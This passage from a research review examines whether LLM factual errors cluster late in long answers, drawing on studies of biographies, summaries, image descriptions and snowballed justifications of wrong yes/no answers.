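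Spataru and colleagues did not test the other 60%, so there is no such evidence for them. Their shuffling also broke up clumps of errors. One false sentence often yields several false claims in a row, and shuffling the claims individually separates them. A text with a few large clumps in random places can therefore score higher than most of its shuffled versions without any tendency to get worse. Shuffling whole sentences would have been a stricter comparison. The test also can rule out only a random order, so it cannot distinguish a model that puts well-known facts first from one whose errors lead to further errors.

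### Do models know which of their claims are false?

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, extended the measurements of error by sentence position to stronger models and investigated whether the models have less knowledge of what they write later. They first sorted Min and colleagues' human labels by sentence position and again found more unsupported claims in ChatGPT's later sentences. They then had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large write biographies, sampled 100 from each model, and scored them with an automated verifier. The study came out in 2025, but these six models date from 2023 and 2024.

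Precision was highest at the beginning of the text. For the two Mistral models, though, it hardly changed with position, while the number of unsupported claims still rose strongly, so the later parts must contain more claims. This may be partly due to how Tu and colleagues assign positions. They place the third of six sentences at 3/6, or 50%, so a six-sentence answer has one sentence in each of the first four fifths and two in the last. The imbalance shrinks in longer answers.

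The models also differed in how often they produced a biography. Claude 3 Opus gave no usable biography for 42% of the people and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30%, usually responding that they lacked information. Mixtral declined only 0.4%. The curves for Claude and Gemini therefore describe people about whom the models had some information. Mixtral's curve also includes people whose biographies may have been guesswork from the first sentence, and biographies that are wrong throughout flatten the average curve.

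To measure what the models knew, Tu and colleagues turned each atomic claim into a question with a proposed answer and asked the model that had written it whether the answer was correct. The claim "Lanny Flaherty is an American" becomes "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" with the proposed answer "American". They computed two scores:

- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
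- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

A model with perfect knowledge of its own claims would score 100% on both Self-Known and Self-Unknown. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus averaged only around 50% on Self-Known, so they endorsed about half of the true claims they had written. Their Self-Unknown scores were well above zero, so they also rejected some of their own false claims when asked about them alone. A false claim that the model rejects this way meets one of the two conditions for a snowballed error. The other is that the model added the claim to support an earlier false one, which Tu and colleagues did not examine.

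The low Self-Known scores depend on which answer options ChatGPT was given. Tu and colleagues first offered it only "true" and "false", then added "none of the above". With the third option, ChatGPT stopped answering "true" for many supported claims but for almost no unsupported ones. Among supported claims, this change was more common for those that had appeared late in the biography. Earlier errors in the biography could not have caused this, since the biography was not part of the prompt. Tu and colleagues conclude that the model is less confident in what it writes later, even when it is correct.

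This is some of the better evidence that late claims are harder in themselves, but vague questions could also explain the result. Late claims may depend more on the sentences around them, so the questions made from them may be vaguer. "None of the above" makes little logical sense after "true" and "false", and a model might choose it because the question is unclear.

In the six later models, both scores changed little with position while unsupported claims accumulated. Tu and colleagues therefore suspect that error propagation also contributes. The scores are not enough to confirm this, because a model can be equally good at judging its early and late claims and still make more mistakes about the late ones.

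They also link the two scores to factual precision F by a formula. Write K for Self-Known and U for Self-Unknown. The share of all its claims that the model judges correct is F × K + (1 − F) × (1 − U). If this share happens to equal the share that really is correct, then

F = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

For K = 50% and U = 70%, the formula gives a precision of 37.5%. It closely matched the human labels for ChatGPT, but it holds only when a model approves as many claims as are true. A model with the same two scores and a real precision of 60% would approve only 42% of its claims, and the formula's estimate of 37.5% would be far too low. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident model also breaks the assumption, by approving more claims than are true.

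In a last experiment, Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages to write from. The models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but the number still rose towards the end of their answers. Tu and colleagues say error propagation is the likely reason. The result counts against the idea that late errors come only from failing memory, as does the decline in accuracy that Min and colleagues saw in PerplexityAI. However, a model can also use up the retrieved passages before it finishes writing, and then it has to rely on memory again.

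### Position and difficulty rise together

A limitation of all these biographies is that later claims tend to be more obscure. Models learn this order from human writers, who usually begin with nationality and profession, then cover the main events of the career, and end with minor details.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of error on nationality and profession, 10% on major career events and 30% on minor details, regardless of what it has already written. Its error rate rises from 2% to 30% if it presents the facts in that order, which is the usual one, and falls from 30% to 2% if it reverses the order. The rise looks exactly like a model losing accuracy as it writes, even though position has no effect on the errors.

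The first and last fifths of a naturally ordered text contain different kinds of facts, so a difference in their error rates may not be due to position. More biographies, a better verifier or a stricter permutation test would not solve this.

### Newer models

The newer evidence on facts recalled from memory comes mainly from open models. Chakrabarti tested eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families and estimated that the error rate rose over the course of a biography for all of them, although the margin of error included zero for two. On WildHallucinations, a set of subjects taken from real conversations between users and chatbots, he found a statistically significant rise for ten of the eleven.

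For more capable models, the closest evidence comes from tasks that involve no recall. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of their six main tasks has a single long correct answer that a program can check piece by piece. In one, the model multiplies two matrices. In another, it swaps A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. The models were more accurate early in their answers than later.

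As with the letter-replacement task, running out of facts cannot explain a decline in the DNA task. The scoring may explain some of it, because the program compares the answer with the solution position by position. If a model skips one letter, all the following letters shift by one position and most of them count as wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results for certain tasks, but they kept the strict version because they considered it more realistic.

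They also edited the DNA answers while keeping the prompt fixed, making some of the model's earlier correct letters wrong or correcting wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Planted errors lowered its accuracy, and corrections raised it by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Length separately lowered accuracy, an effect they estimated statistically instead of testing by manipulation. This drop levelled off early, with 95% of it complete after about 67 letters.

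In the DNA task, earlier errors are one cause of later ones. It is unclear how much this effect contributes to the decline in accuracy in biographies. A model that copies letters by rule has to keep its place in the sequence, and wrong letters may make that harder, while a wrong birth year may not make it harder to recall which university the person attended.

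## Where errors fall in summaries and image descriptions

A model that summarises a document or describes a photograph doesn't have to remember facts about the subject, because they are in its input throughout. Late errors mostly persist in these tasks, which suggests that running out of reliably remembered facts is not their only cause. The relevant measure is faithfulness to the input rather than factual precision.

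Supplying the facts rules out memory as a cause of later errors, but the later material may still be harder. A model describing a photograph of a living room can start with the sofa and the dog and end with the blurred shapes on a shelf, running out of easy material much as it would when writing from memory. This is much less likely with a document of several thousand words, so long summaries are a stricter test of whether position itself affects the error rate.

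### Summaries of long documents

Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini summarise Wikipedia articles. Llama also summarised research preprints, biomedical papers and government reports. The inputs ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For each input length, the researchers requested a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one whose target length grew with the input, reaching 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest inputs.

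In symbols, if s(d, c) is the checking program's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly passage d of the source implies claim c, their faithfulness measure for a stretch of text with m claims is

faithfulness = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ s(dⱼ, cᵢ)

A claim that scores 0.2 against one passage and 0.9 against another counts as 0.9. If the only other claim in the stretch has a best score of 0.5, the stretch scores 0.7.

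Yang and colleagues then cut each summary into five equal parts. In Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia inputs, the parts scored 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67. The sensitivity score condenses such a row into one number, the mean of the first four parts minus the last, times 100:

(0.74 + 0.79 + 0.74 + 0.77) / 4 = 0.76, and (0.76 − 0.67) × 100 = 9.0

A positive score means faithfulness drops at the end. (The paper's text reverses the subtraction, but its tables follow this order.) GPT-4o mini's faithfulness dropped further on the same inputs, from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last, for a sensitivity of 10.8.

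Scores for a single input length are noisy. For example, Qwen's sensitivity is 11.0 for inputs of 6,000 tokens and 1.5 for inputs of 7,000. For the Wikipedia summaries, averages over all eight input lengths are more stable. The five middle columns show the faithfulness of the long summaries.

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Sensitivity, long | Sensitivity, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
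| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral is the exception. In its long summaries, the sensitivity was zero or negative at six of the eight input lengths, so the last part was about as faithful as the rest. At seven of the eight lengths, though, its short summaries were less faithful at the end.

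Yang and colleagues conclude that longer summaries amplify the late drop. Their figures support this for Llama and Qwen, but GPT-4o mini and Mistral have higher sensitivity in their short summaries. The long summaries were also shorter than intended. For 7,000-token inputs, the target was 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models averaged between 751 and 925. When asked for long summaries of long inputs, models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. Yang and colleagues excluded those outputs, so the scores cover only the comparatively successful summaries.

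The curve's shape differs between models. GPT-4o mini's faithfulness declines from the first part onwards, as expected from error propagation or a growing context. Llama's hardly changes until the last part. On the other three kinds of document, its long summaries average 0.79, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.75 from the first part to the last, and the first part scored lower than the second in 20 of 24 combinations of document type and input length. Llama's late drop appears on all four kinds of document, with a positive sensitivity at every input length, but it looks more like a problem with the ending than a gradual decline.

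One possible reason is that summaries often close with a general judgement, such as a remark on someone's lasting influence, that may not appear in the source. The scoring could add to the effect because it compares each claim with one passage at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines two distant passages may score low against both. There is no direct evidence here for either explanation, and Mistral's flat curve is evidence against the idea that the scoring program simply marks down whatever comes last.

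*From Single to Multi* (2024) examined summaries that combine information on one topic from several news articles or dialogues, using detailed annotations of the relevant information in each. Here too, hallucinations were more likely in the later sections of the summaries, however many documents the model received.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in text. Their image descriptions are easier to check than summaries because the photographs in COCO, a widely used collection, come with annotations for 80 kinds of object. A program lists the objects a description mentions and marks any missing from the annotations as hallucinated. This word matching is crude. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption that calls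 an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the sun, where the program counts "people" as a hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues also had to drop the word "orange", which models mostly used for the colour.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that hallucinated objects become markedly more frequent later in image descriptions written by three open models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. They asked whether length itself causes this rise.

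To measure where the hallucinations fall, they gave each object a position score:

PoScore = position of the object's token in the description / number of tokens in the description

An object named at token 80 of a 100-token description scores 0.8. This score alone helps pick out hallucinated objects. A randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time in each model, compared with 50% by chance.

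Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, but the very last objects are not especially likely to be hallucinated. A position cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of real objects catches only 4.3% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 4.8% of Qwen-VL-Chat's, about what random guessing would catch.

Zheng and colleagues then cropped 50 images to a central square with about a third of the original area and annotated the results again by hand. In a second experiment, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the description. This suggests that the risk of hallucination depends on the content of the image, not only on the length of the description.

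The added sentences also lengthen the text before the description, so the longer context alone could explain that experiment's result. Zheng and colleagues addressed much of this problem in a follow-up, where they supplied zero, one or two sentences about the image and padded every prompt to four sentences with empty requests for detail. Hallucinations came earlier when the prompt gave more information about the image. Cropping avoids the problem because it adds no text.

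Their explanation is that the model tries to give a complete description and avoids repeating what the text already covers. When it runs out of objects it recognises, it starts naming objects that would plausibly be there. This is close to facts exhaustion, with visible objects in place of remembered facts. Another of their results fits the idea. When they put five different prompts to the model about the same image, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects, on average across models, turned up in just one of the five answers. A chance slip that led to further errors would probably produce more varied mistakes. (A later section covers experiments that plant false statements in conversations about images.)

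Chen and colleagues came closer to separating position from difficulty. Models usually mention large, prominent objects before small ones, which are harder to recognise. Position and difficulty are linked in the same way in biographies, where obscure facts come last. Chen and colleagues told the models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see elements first and the prominent ones afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly looked at objects that appeared in both the usual and the reordered descriptions.

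In LLaVA-1.5-13B, many hallucinations moved to the beginning of the text, and an object's position became much less useful for predicting whether it was real. The size of the effect varied between models. At least in LLaVA, much of the late rise in hallucinations depends on the order in which the model mentions easy and hard objects. However, besides changing the order, asking for things that are hard to see may itself encourage a model to name things that are not there.

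### Attention as an explanation

A common explanation for late errors in summaries and image descriptions is that the model attends less and less to its source and more to its own text. Yang and colleagues examined this for summaries. They divided the document and the summary that followed it into blocks of 100 tokens and computed the attention from the summary's first, middle and last sentences to each block, averaged over tokens.

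A correlation in two models between falling attention to the document and falling faithfulness would not show that one causes the other. Attention falls partly because the weights that a token gives to all earlier tokens add up to 1, so the average weight per earlier token shrinks as the text grows. After a document of 7,000 tokens, this average is 1/7,000 at the start of the summary and 1/8,000 after another 1,000 tokens, an eighth lower, whether or not the model uses the document less effectively. Anything else that changes towards the end of a summary, such as a turn to general conclusions, will also correlate with attention.

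Image descriptions clearly show how such a correlation misleads. Earlier work had found that models attend more to the image when they name a real object than when they hallucinate one. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 photographs, then compared objects at the same position in the text. At most positions, the hallucinated objects received as much attention as the real ones or more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

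Suppose attention is higher early in a description than late, and slightly higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones at both points.

| | Attention, early | Attention, late | Share of objects that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 10 | 5 | 80% | 9 |
| Hallucinated objects | 11 | 6 | 20% | 7 |

A model's average attention to the image is lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones only because most hallucinated objects come late in the text, when attention to the image is low for every object. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because a model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, and it repeats real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference mostly disappeared.

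None of this rules out a causal role for attention. Evidence for one has to come from changing the attention and observing the text. Some methods do this by strengthening attention to the image while the model writes, and Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can substantially reduce hallucinated objects, though often at the cost of fluent text. (A later section covers the methods that Yang and colleagues tried on summaries.)

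### Small models and newer replications

The summaries and image descriptions show that late errors are common even when the model is given the source, so fading memory cannot be their only cause. The image experiments are also evidence against length being the only cause, and they suggest that something like facts exhaustion happens wherever a model covers the easy material first. Most of the models were small, old or both. In the summary study, GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the other three models have seven or eight billion parameters.

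For images, Chen and colleagues repeated the basic measurement on newer models, using 5,000 photographs and counting only the first mention of each object. The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later in its description than a randomly chosen real one.

| Model | Share of objects hallucinated | Hallucinated object comes later |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25% | 83% |
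| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23% | 83% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26% | 89% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 72% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B scores higher here than the 71% that Zheng and colleagues found, perhaps partly because leaving out repeated mentions removes many real objects from the later sentences. The three newer models hallucinate less, and position predicts less accurately which of the objects they mention are real, though still well above chance for all three. Shorter descriptions do not explain the weaker effect in Qwen3-VL, which wrote the longest ones.

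Chen and colleagues had only enough computing power to test small open models, and they caution that frontier models may behave differently. The closest evidence on frontier models is still the benchmark by Amit and colleagues. In one of its tasks, the model has to find several items hidden in a long text, so it is given the facts, as it is when summarizing. But the task has one correct answer, so the model does not have to make the choices a summary requires about what to include and how to end.

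## Experiments that vary the length and topic of an answer

The image experiments separated position from difficulty by changing the order in which a model mentions objects. For facts recalled from memory, Zhao and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the causes of late errors. They controlled how much GPT-4o wrote, what it wrote about and what text came before. Their results only partly support facts exhaustion, the explanation they favoured.

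### Asking for 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues used the 183 people from Min and colleagues' biographies and 140 subjects that are not people, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. They asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to write about every subject once each at around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, changing only the length in the prompt.

Their verifier is the two-level method that checks claims against Wikipedia and then Google, and it agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims. Before the Google search, a language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error. The 89% is an overall figure, so the verifier may make more mistakes on the obscure details that long answers contain.

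Factual precision fell as the requested length rose. For biographies, it fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

### How often the added text is wrong

These averages understate the change, because a 500-word answer also contains the accurate material that a 100-word answer would. Suppose that every 100 words contain c claims and that the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. The long biography then has 5c claims, of which 9.5% are wrong, and its first 100 words account for 5.5% of c. The error rate of the other 400 words is

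(5 × 9.5% − 5.5%) / 4 = 10.5%

The added text is therefore wrong almost twice as often as the first 100 words. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives 3.4% for the added text and 1.9% for the first 100 words.

The figure for 200-word biographies makes it possible to split the added text further.

| Part of the biography | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 5.5% |
| Words 101–200 | 10.1% |
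| Words 201–500 | 10.6% |

On this estimate, the error rate does nearly all of its rising between the first and second hundred words, then hardly changes. If a model gradually ran out of reliable facts, the rate should keep rising.

The first assumption has little effect on the result. If the added text had a fifth fewer claims per word, its error rate would be 10.8% instead of 10.5%. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a 100-word biography summarizes a whole life, while the first 100 words of a long one may cover only the years up to university. If those first 100 words had an error rate of 8%, the rate for the rest would be 9.9%, and the difference between the two would be much smaller.

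Zhao and colleagues asked for 100-word and 200-word biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. A false sentence in the 200-word version says he became chief justice of a state high court in 2009, and they present it as a speculative detail introduced by the extra length. But the 100-word version already includes the appointment and dates it to February 2010, so the error does not fit the explanation that the model ran out of facts.

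### Length as a sign of error

Zhao and colleagues set the length themselves, so their main result is stronger evidence than a comparison of answers that happen to differ in length, which is hard to interpret.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, compares the lengths of right and wrong answers to short factual questions. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three standard collections. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time for Llama and 69% for Mistral, compared with 50% by chance. Semantic entropy, a detection method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 77% and 73% on the same scale. Averaging the length over ten sampled answers raised the scores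 for length to 72% and 71%.

These answers are too short for a model to run out of facts, and nobody assigned their lengths. A model that does not know the answer may hedge or add background, so ignorance may cause both the length and the error. *The Illusion of Progress* also suggests that a first error may lead to further false statements, which would make the wrong answer longer. The scoring probably contributes as well, because answers that the judging model classifies as refusals count as wrong, and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name or a date.

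When different models are compared, longer answers can instead go with higher accuracy. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal research, the rank correlation between answer length and accuracy was about 0.7, probably because more capable models also write more. GPT-5.5 was an exception. It had the second-highest accuracy with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320.

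Adjusting statistically for length does not easily solve the problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a small test in which a model answered 50 questions from the same retrieved documents under three instructions: answer in one short sentence, answer from the context, or answer in detail. The short answers had the highest faithfulness scores. After the scores were adjusted for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers at 0.82 and short ones at 0.71. But the instructions work largely by changing the length, so the adjustment also removes much of their effect. The adjusted scores therefore do not show which instruction gives a reader fewer false claims.

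### Do errors come in runs?

Zhao and colleagues first looked for error propagation in the order of right and wrong claims. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims, and computed its autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value is related to the value k places later:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t and x̄ is the average for that biography. A coefficient of 0 means that knowing one claim is wrong does not help predict whether the other is wrong.

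The average coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight positions apart. For neighbouring claims, GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a coefficient of about 0.1, and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 0.18. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error propagation exists but is weak and brief.

With an average error rate of 9%, a coefficient of 0.1 means an 18% chance of error after a wrong claim and 8% after a correct one, so the risk more than doubles. Chakrabarti reports ratios of only 1.08 to 1.71 for small Qwen3 models and calls the effect snowballing, although those models make so many errors that the ratio cannot rise as far. The two studies disagree less about the size of the effect than their descriptions suggest.

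The coefficient also measures more than propagation. If GPT-4o's sentences contain about as many claims as ChatGPT's did in 2023, roughly three quarters of neighbouring pairs of claims come from the same sentence. Single false sentences that contain several false claims would then make the coefficient overstate propagation.

The method also misses lasting effects. Suppose an error in the opening sentence raises the error rate from 8% to 16% throughout the rest of the biography. The biography's average error rate also rises, and the formula subtracts that average. The remaining variation looks random, with a coefficient near zero at every distance. The subtraction prevents differences between easy and hard subjects from being mistaken for propagation, but it also means that a coefficient near zero cannot rule out lasting effects from an early error.

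### A false first sentence

To test for such consequences, Zhao and colleagues had a model make the first sentence of each biography false, then had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered version. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Factual precision | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
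| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The second sentence became slightly less accurate, but the text after the first sentence became slightly more accurate overall. This is good evidence against long cascades of errors. The continuations had about 59 claims each, so one more false claim in every altered biography would have lowered precision after the first sentence by about 1.7 percentage points.

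However, the planted errors were mild. Even after three rounds of prompting, 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were correct. The change therefore added fewer than one false claim per biography, unless the first sentences contained more than seven claims on average. Many of these claims were also details that little else depends on. A wrong birthday hardly affects what a model then writes about an actor's films, whereas a model that wrongly answers "No" to a yes/no question has to justify that answer.

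The model could also ignore the error. In one example, the altered sentence places the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence correctly describes his show on a Cleveland station, and the biography ends by calling him a Cleveland radio personality. The altered biography also omits his date of birth, which the original version gets wrong. Such omissions may explain why precision later in the text rose slightly.

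GPT-4o could name Trivisonno's city correctly, but a model that makes an error of its own has often learned little about the subject, so it has less correct information to draw on. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) studied errors that models made themselves in *From Architecture to Output*. Three models answered 200 short but difficult factual questions in full sentences. The researchers kept 111 answers in which at least one later claim built on a wrong fact. They replaced the wrong fact with either the correct one or a different wrong one, removed the text after it and had the model continue.

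With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. A different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop is not strong evidence of error propagation. Among the 97 answers that could be compared, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that chance can easily explain. When asked the question separately, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items.

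Whether the inserted fact was true made no detectable difference in either study, perhaps for opposite reasons. GPT-4o often had enough knowledge to continue correctly after a false sentence, while the models that Sadi and colleagues tested often had too little to continue correctly even after a true one. The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% is also partly due to selection, because the chosen answers had already gone wrong in a particular way. Sadi and colleagues note that the models may have invented some of the later claims independently of the opening, and that these claims may have appeared less often after a new opening by chance.

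The errors that Amit and colleagues planted in the DNA task had a larger effect, lowering the chance of a correct next letter by about 23 percentage points on average. But those errors could alter much of the preceding answer, while the false first sentence in a biography changed about one claim in sixty. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how many errors the context contains and how much the next step relies on them.

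### More text on another topic

To test the effect of long context, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a biography in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. The first section covered either early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. This test is cleaner because the topic and length of the scored text stayed the same while the amount of text before it changed.

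Precision in the career section hardly changed with the length of the preceding text. When the career section followed a section on early life, its precision was 92.50% with about 100 words of preceding text and 92.26% with about 400. When it followed a section on personal life, its precision was 92.49% with about 150 words and 92.79% with about 450.

This result is also evidence against one form of error propagation. A longer first section usually contains more errors, yet the career section after it was no less accurate, so errors about someone's childhood do not seem to make GPT-4o less accurate about their career.

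The test doesn't measure what happens in the first 100 words, because the career section never came first. It would miss an effect that sets in early and then levels off, like the drop of about 43 percentage points that Amit and colleagues associated with length in the DNA task, because even the shortest condition has 100 words of context. The test also stops at 500 words, which is short for a model that can take in entire books, so it provides little evidence about answers of several thousand words.

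### One topic or two

To test for facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared answers of about 400 words on one topic with answers of the same length on two. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about the same person's career. In the two-topic condition, it covered both topics in one answer, with 200 words on each, and wrote a second answer with the order reversed. Both conditions therefore produced about 400 words on each topic in total, but only the single-topic condition required GPT-4o to write them in a single answer.

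| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 2.25 points |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 2.86 points |

For personal life and career, the difference lay between these two values.

As with the requested lengths, the averages understate the change in the added text. If the first 200 words on a topic are as accurate as a 200-word section, the error rate rises from 12% in those words to about 16% in the next 200 for early life and career, and from about 15% to 20% for early life and personal life. Length alone cannot explain this, since total length is the same in both conditions.

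Error propagation within a topic could explain some of the result. A false claim about where someone grew up may lead to false claims about their school, and switching to their career would stop the error from spreading further. Changing topic gives the model new facts to draw on and also moves it away from its earlier mistakes. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and neither can the falsified first sentences, because so few later claims depended on them.

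### What facts exhaustion leaves unexplained

In the biographies with an unaltered first sentence, precision fell by five percentage points between the first sentence and the second, and only a little further after that. The initial drop was the largest in the study, about twice the effect of topic. It came too early to be exhaustion in the ordinary sense, because GPT-4o had not run out of facts about Harrison Ford after one sentence.

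A weaker version of the explanation fits better, in which the model opens with the facts that are easiest to get right and everything after that is harder. Topics also differ in difficulty. The career sections were about 92.5% accurate, and the average for early life and career was 88.27%. If each section has about the same number of claims, early life was roughly 84% accurate. This gap of about eight points is larger than any effect of length or context in the study. Biographies often turn to childhood and education soon after the opening sentence, which may help explain why precision drops so early.

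Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, came close to a stricter test, in which the model cannot choose its facts. They wrote 600 long prompts, each asking for five specific facts about one subject, and also asked the five questions separately. Across 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy in the long answers fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The prompt fixes which facts to include and in what order, so the model cannot leave the difficult ones for the end.

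The questions may still run from easy to hard, because the language model that wrote them from Wikipedia articles may have begun with the more prominent facts. The comparison with separate questions is stronger evidence. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time, and where the two formats disagreed, the separate answer was usually correct. When it was, the model could give the right answer but failed to do so in the longer text, so facts exhaustion cannot explain the error.

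Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, accuracy was 24%, compared with 45%. They take this to confirm snowballing. But half their subjects came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages they sampled and half from the least-viewed, so pooling the subjects would produce such runs even if no answer affected the next. Subtracting each answer's own average, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have removed most of that effect.

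## Experiments in which a model answers first and explains afterwards

Little in a biography depends on the kind of detail that Zhao and colleagues falsified. Zhang and colleagues instead studied snowballing with yes/no questions, where the whole explanation depends on the first word of the answer. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in spring 2023 and added Llama 2 70B Chat for the version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

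### Questions that force a checkable claim

They wrote three sets of 500 questions, and within each set the right answer is always the same.

| Set | Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer has to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Is this number, a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? | Yes | A factorisation |
| Senators | Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | A senator who did both |
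| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can one get from this city to that one? | No | A flight that is not on the list |

When every question in a set has the same correct answer, every error goes in the same direction and needs a particular kind of false claim to support it, which is easy to find and check. A model that correctly calls a number prime has no factors to list. In the flight questions, some flights leave the starting city and at least one reaches the destination, so looking at a single flight is not enough to determine the answer.

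Because every question in a set has the same right answer, a model's accuracy reflects its bias toward one answer as well as its ability. On the first set, a model would score 100% by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite.

### From 9677 to the verification question

GPT-4 falsely claimed that 9677 is 13 × 745. The error is visible from the last digits alone, because the product ends in 5. To test claims of this kind, Zhang and colleagues extracted the two factors and asked about each separately.

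For the senators, the researchers asked whether the named person had represented the state and whether the college was that person's alma mater. For the flights, they supplied the list again and asked whether the invented flight was valid. The model sometimes repeated its false claim. For example, GPT-4 had named Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, as a graduate of Dartmouth College, which he never attended. In the new session it repeated this and added that he had graduated in 1917.

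GPT-4 began 95.7% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.4% of its answers that way. On average, GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%, and a justification followed every wrong answer. ChatGPT later rejected 67% of its false claims, GPT-4 87% and Llama 94%. These are averages over three question sets with very different results. The table gives the share of questions that each model got wrong and the share of the resulting false claims that it later rejected.

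| Model | Primes: wrong | Rejected | Senators: wrong | Rejected | Flights: wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 68% | 37% | 31% | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 75% | 93% | 87% | 74% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50% | 87% | 53% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 99% | 97% | 53% | 90% | 76% | 93% |

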